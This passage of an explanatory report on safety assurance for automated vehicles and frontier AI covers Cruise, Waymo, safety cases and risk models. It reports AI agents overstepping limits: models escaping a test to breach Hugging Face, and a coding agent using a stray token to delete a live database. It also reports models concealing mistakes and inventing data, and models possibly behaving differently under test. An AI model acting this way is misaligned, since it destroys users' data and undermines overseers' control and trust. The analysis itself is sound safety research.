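Independence also lets investigators criticise the regulator as well as the company. The US board can only recommend changes, and courts may not use its finding of probable cause in a lawsuit for damages. Both limits make it easier for companies to cooperate. Each lesson is more useful when aircraft share a design, since a fault in one airliner concerns every airline that flies the type.

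Failures of medical AI are harder to learn from. A tumour that a model missed may not come to light for a year, and the hospital may then blame the radiologist. Investigations of automated vehicle crashes have also left gaps. *Safety assurance for automated systems in transport* (Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman) examines fatal crashes, two of which involved safety-critical functions developed with machine learning. No regulator's report on those two gave detailed findings on the models or their training data. Without that detail, investigators can establish what a car did but may be unable to explain it.

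### Cruise's missing sentence

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and the system can work quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in California on 23 January 2026, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency opened an investigation.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and did not recognise that she was underneath, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. The car's designers had treated the roadside as a safer place to stop than a traffic lane, which is usually right.

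Cruise staff met officials the next day and showed them video, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company then recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

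Direct access to the car's recordings would have helped more than the kind of immunity pilots have, because officials would not have had to rely on Cruise's description. Immunity would be a poor remedy here because it encourages individuals to admit honest mistakes, whereas Cruise was a company with a duty to report and a financial interest in keeping its permits.

### Waymo and the school buses

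Crash reports cannot reveal dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces the problem to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo had already programmed them to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind a stopped school bus as being in the way and make it drive on. The rule about blocking buses had not changed, so a review limited to that rule would have found nothing new.

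| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case |
| October | NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updated all 3,067 cars |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall report |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the fix had worked |

The recall was therefore mostly a formality, since every car already had the update. The repair was impressively fast, but the fault had also spread quickly. NHTSA (2025) estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 14 million miles between mid-September and the first updates. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hurt.

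Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that schools in Austin recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA now says most of the incidents it knows of came after the fix. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses.

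A second fix also fell short. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway construction zones. Waymo withdrew from freeways, updated its software and began to return on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall began on 1 October. Effective 11 November, California barred the cars from its freeways because of "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

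Waymo has found it easier to restrict where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, one of them detected floodwater on a fast road and slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo began that same day to keep its cars away from roads with a high risk of such flooding. It used weather controls and map changes while its engineers were still working on a permanent remedy.

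## Applying these methods to general-purpose AI

When floodwater caused problems for Waymo's cars, the company could keep them off roads likely to flood. The developer of a general-purpose model can do much less to restrict how it is used, because people use the same model to write software, draft contracts and ask about their health. Even so, researchers have tried several of the established methods on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and AI companies have begun to adopt some of them.

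### Hazard analysis of a research assistant

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that helps researchers inside an AI company. It lists 18 hazards and six losses for the company, including lost productivity and damage to its reputation. It then analyzes one hazard in detail, in which the agent sends secret code to outsiders.

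The agent's operators can shut it down, and an analyst using STPA can ask much the same questions about the timing of that command as about a train's brakes. The operators could fail to shut the agent down while data is leaking, shut it down when nothing is wrong, act too late, or leave it off long after they have solved the problem. The analyst can identify these failures without knowing how the model produces its answers. Rismani and colleagues likewise left out the model's architecture when they analysed a text-to-image generator.

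The study concludes that STPA can find causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. In 2025, the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. But the study analyzed a published scenario instead of a company's own system, so it can't show how many real hazards those workshops overlooked.

It also cites a pilot at Google that is relevant to the usual complaint about STPA, that it takes too much effort. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of an online service. An earlier analysis that found the same defects would probably have been enough to prevent at least four major incidents.

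### Risk models from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers also use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often accidents will happen. They start with an event such as a burst pipe, trace what follows if each safeguard works or fails, and add up the frequencies of all the sequences of events that damage the reactor core.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers should do something similar. They object that companies mostly measure what a model can do, such as how well it finds security flaws. An ability is a source of risk, so a test score should be one input to a risk estimate, along with a scenario that leads from the ability to the harm.

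Here is a small example for a coding agent, with invented numbers:

| Step in the scenario | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| The agent meets an error that it cannot fix in the normal way | 1 in 50 tasks |
| It tries to fix the error by deleting something | 1 in 1,000 such errors |
| It has a password that lets it delete customer data | 1 in 10 |
| The company has no usable backup | 1 in 20 |

Multiplying the four gives

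1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1 in 10 million tasks

If people gave such agents 10 million tasks a day, about one company a day would permanently lose its data. The last two steps may also share a cause. If the same password opens both the database and the backups, the final factor rises to 1 and losses become 20 times as frequent.

For a reactor, many of the numbers come from records of how often pumps and valves break down. The 1 in 1,000 in this example would have to come from experts' judgement or from tests of one version of one model. Touzet and colleagues recommend questioning experts in a structured way, checking how accurate their estimates are, and stating the uncertainty explicitly. This is good advice, but if the estimate still ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the result is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 from this step alone.

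Touzet and colleagues compared five fields: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply regardless of the estimate, such as aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. They think AI needs such requirements too. In their view, current models are too opaque to support them, so they call for research into models with provable safety properties. In the meantime, a company can enforce some fixed requirements outside the model, for example by giving an agent no way to obtain the database password, so that it cannot delete the database whatever it does.

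Risk modelling has started to enter official practice. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company assesses risks. The framework covers released models and, for certain risks, models that only its staff use.

### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) set out four components of a model's safety case: the safety objectives, the arguments that the developer has met them, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. At the time, developers could argue that their models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous models, they would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm.

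The argument that an AI system is safe because its abilities are limited is convincing only while they stay limited. It is like calling a vehicle safe because it cannot exceed 10 km/h, which stops being a valid reason once someone fits a bigger engine.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, support using safety cases for frontier AI but think AI researchers have left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that most of the AI work they reviewed builds the argument after the model exists, to justify releasing it. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash during testing. A safety case for a model should therefore begin before training, for instance with choosing training methods that limit the model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, and continue until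 the developer withdraws the model.

They also found faults in the arguments themselves. One published template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. The safety case for the driverless train had a similar gap, because it didn't explain why a system that could find dummies would also find people.

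Feakins and colleagues warn that developers who drop other industries' methods can no longer cite those industries' experience to support what they do. This seems right, although that experience is weaker support than it sounds. Habli, a co-author, had previously said that the evidence for the value of safety cases was poor, even in the industries that use them.

Some AI researchers think safety cases are not worth the effort. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that justify high confidence, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development, so the disagreement on this point may be mostly about terminology.

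OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, partly addresses the complaint about timing. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment, where a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

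OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Aviation regulators would not certify an aircraft whose maker acknowledged the same difficulty with its flight controls.

### Incidents and outside reviewers

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an internal cybersecurity test and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could fully test their hacking abilities, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

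Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing the breach as AI "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. Investigators of the Uber crash similarly criticised the company as well as the inattentive operator.

In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with reports on six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that concealed mistakes, invented data and uploaded files to the public internet without asking. Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer.

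This is faster than most accident investigations, but OpenAI decides which cases to disclose and writes the reports. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership. Airline pilots, by contrast, can report to NASA, which has no stake in the airline's reputation.

Several proposals would give outside reviewers a bigger role. According to Singh, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will let outside evaluators see about as much as their own staff can. OpenAI also supports the part of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, that would require independent verification. Singh asks what companies would have to do in response to the evaluators' findings. The Nimrod's independent adviser also had access, but neither the adviser nor the ministry challenged the safety case.

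OpenAI has meanwhile tightened its own rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses safety cases. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. American nuclear regulators have traditionally approved reactors in similar stages, with one permit for construction and a separate licence for operation, whereas OpenAI approves its own models.

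### Filling in the entries for a coding agent

An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how the parts of assurance apply to a real product. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of its systems used for testing. When the agent had trouble with a credential, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

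Suppose a similar company wanted to assure such an agent in the way a railway assures an obstacle detector.

| Part of assurance | What the company can write | What stays blank |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Change the code in the staging environment as developers ask, and run the tests | A complete list of what developers will ask for |
| Hazards | The agent deletes customer data, publishes a password or adds a security flaw | Hazards from abilities that nobody has tested |
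| Operating environment | One code library, one test server and a list of permitted tools | The range of text the agent will read, some of it possibly written by attackers |
| Integrity level | Nothing that an assessor would recognise | The whole entry |
| Failure rate | How often the agent attempts a forbidden action on a fixed set of test tasks | How often it causes rare, serious harm in real use |
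| Safe state | Stopped, with its access withdrawn and the data restored from a backup | A remedy for actions that no backup can reverse, such as publishing a password |
| Change control | The versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the tests to repeat before changing any of them | Grounds for applying old evidence to a new model |

The operating environment seems easy to specify, and PocketOS had in effect specified one, since its coding agent was supposed to stay in staging. A car can end up outside its operational design domain (ODD) because it starts to rain, but the agent left its environment through its own actions. The company therefore has to enforce the boundary as well as describe it, for example by keeping tokens for the live systems out of any file the agent can access.

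The closest thing to an integrity level is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. The framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

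An aviation development assurance level (DAL) depends on what happens if a particular function fails, whereas OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. A model therefore gets the same rating whether it edits a car rental website or the software for a ventilator. These thresholds would not capture the loss at PocketOS. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its threshold framework in August after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

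The approach in the medical software standard is more useful. Developers assume that the software will fail, and they can lower its safety class by adding safeguards outside it. A company can do the same for a coding agent without knowing anything about the model, by working out what the agent's most harmful command would do and removing its permission to run that command.

The formula for failure-free testing requires about three million representative tasks without serious damage to show with 95 percent confidence that the agent causes such damage in fewer than one task in a million. A popular coding agent might complete that many in a few days, whereas a driverless train would need millions of hours to encounter people on the track often enough for a comparable test. The harder conditions to meet are that somebody notices every failure, the tasks resemble future ones, and the model stays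 the same.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where testing before use was not enough. The company let staff use a model that could work by itself for very long periods, then paused access after the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. The engineers turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work. They then restored limited access.

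When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no rates. The replay used situations in which the model had already misbehaved, and such failures had guided the design of the safeguards, so it falls short of the independent test set that EASA requires for an aircraft's detector. The episode is still a good example of the learning from service described in the previous section, and OpenAI caught the problem while few people were using the model.

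A coding agent has a safe state in the sense that someone can stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself goes down, which is the same fail-safe principle as a reactor's trip circuit. But an agent that issued one command a second could carry out 35 more commands in that time, and any one of them could delete a database.

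Stopping the agent is therefore enough only if its earlier actions are reversible. For instance, a cloud provider could keep deleted volumes for a week before erasing them. This would give an otherwise irreversible command a safe state, but would require some extra storage.

Change control is also complicated because the company that uses an agent often does not make the model. The PocketOS agent came from Cursor and its model from Anthropic, and either could issue a new version. EASA allows developers to build on another company's model if they deactivate the functions they don't need. That is difficult with a language model, because its abilities to write code, letters and recipes all depend on the same weights. A fixed set of coding tests, like those in an FDA change plan, could show that a new version is no worse at the old tasks, but not what else it had learned to do.

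### Power plants and weapons treaties

Supporters of stricter AI regulation often point to nuclear power and aviation, where a developer has to convince a public authority that a product is safe before anyone depends on it. Others who compare AI to nuclear technology have weapons control in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and separates those on domestic safety regulation from those on early nuclear history, military strategy and international agreements.

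| | Plant safety | Weapons treaties |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | A known operator may have an accident | A state may build something in secret or start an arms race |
| **Usual model** | A national regulator, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or an arms control treaty |
| **What researchers want to borrow** | Risk limits, inspections, incident reports, liability rules | Inspections across borders, limits on the spread of the technology, control of key materials |
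| **Main obstacle for AI** | Opaque models and unclear safety goals | Software is hard to detect, and states disagree about the risks |

Some researchers want to track advanced computer chips as inspectors track uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once someone releases a trained model's weights, hardware controls may no longer contain the model. Countries may also reject international controls. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it.

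These problems are serious for a treaty, whose inspectors may have to detect secret programmes in other countries. They are much less serious for a domestic regulator, whose inspectors can ask for a licensed company's records and require its staff to answer questions. The argument that software is easier to hide than uranium is therefore a poor reason to reject nuclear-style safety regulation of known companies.

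Hatz finds the literature on domestic regulation quite optimistic. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below set limits, instead of leaving others to show that a model is dangerous. Another would borrow nuclear liability law, which often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance. Researchers also want a single outside body with enough technical expertise to follow a model through development, testing and use.

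Some propose that private firms audit a developer's security and management, while public bodies evaluate the most safety-critical models themselves. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own engineers to help certify the 737 MAX is a reason to take the case for public evaluation seriously.

The optimism mostly concerns institutions. A regulator can set a risk limit, but someone still has to measure the risk, and AI developers know far less about how their models can fail than reactor designers know about reactors. Feakins and colleagues respond that the organisation matters even more when the technology is hard to understand. They criticise the suggestion that arguments based on a company's safety culture suit only models with low capabilities. People in the nuclear industry would probably agree that the organisation matters, since the industry responded to Three Mile Island by having operators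 inspect one another's plants.

### Adversaries, new abilities and unsolved questions

Sceptics think frontier models differ from trains and reactors in ways that better institutions cannot fix. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually assure a system only for stated operating conditions and concentrate on its intended use rather than deliberate abuse. These limits are hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer sells it for almost any task and expects some users to attack it.

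An adversary also changes the mathematics. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request but gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 ways of wording it. An ordinary user would almost never see the failure. A program that tried 10,000 wordings at random would have a chance of success of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The attacker could then share the successful wording with others, and the system's failure rate would be close to 100 percent when they used it. By contrast, when glare blinds a train's camera, nobody has searched for the angle that makes it fail. Railways and nuclear plants also have to consider saboteurs, but they have traditionally treated security as separate from safety, with its own methods.

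New abilities cause a different problem, because repeating every old test after a change can leave the new behaviour untested. A retrained obstacle detector may miss different people, but it still only detects obstacles. OpenAI's earlier models tended to give up when something blocked a task, whereas the long-running model often kept trying, so tests that had been adequate for the earlier models were inadequate for it.

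A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Failure-free testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Volkswagen broke this assumption by selling diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might come to distinguish tests from real use without anyone planning it, and investigators would then have no specific line of code to find.

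Monitoring real use helps with this, as measuring exhaust on the road did. It helps less with harmful actions that a model would take only in rare circumstances, because the first one observed might be the accident itself.

Long, a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at the University of York, argues that applying these methods to advanced AI quickly raises unsolved scientific questions in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how to describe agents and their goals. One difficulty is where to draw the system boundary, which separates what the designer has to assure from the surrounding environment. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the designer has to answer for things beyond anyone's control.

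The boundary for the train can enclose the camera, computer and brakes, but it is less clear whether the boundary for a coding agent should include a program that the agent wrote last week and that is still running, or a second agent to which it passed part of the work. A company can settle many such cases with rules, such as forbidding the agent to start other agents, but it cannot do so while also selling the agent for its ability to organise large projects by itself.

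Long's argument is stronger for some claims than for others. A developer can keep the password for a live database away from a coding assistant without a theory of agents. But a developer who gives a much more capable model wide access, and claims that it will not misuse that access, needs a way to establish what the model will try to do.
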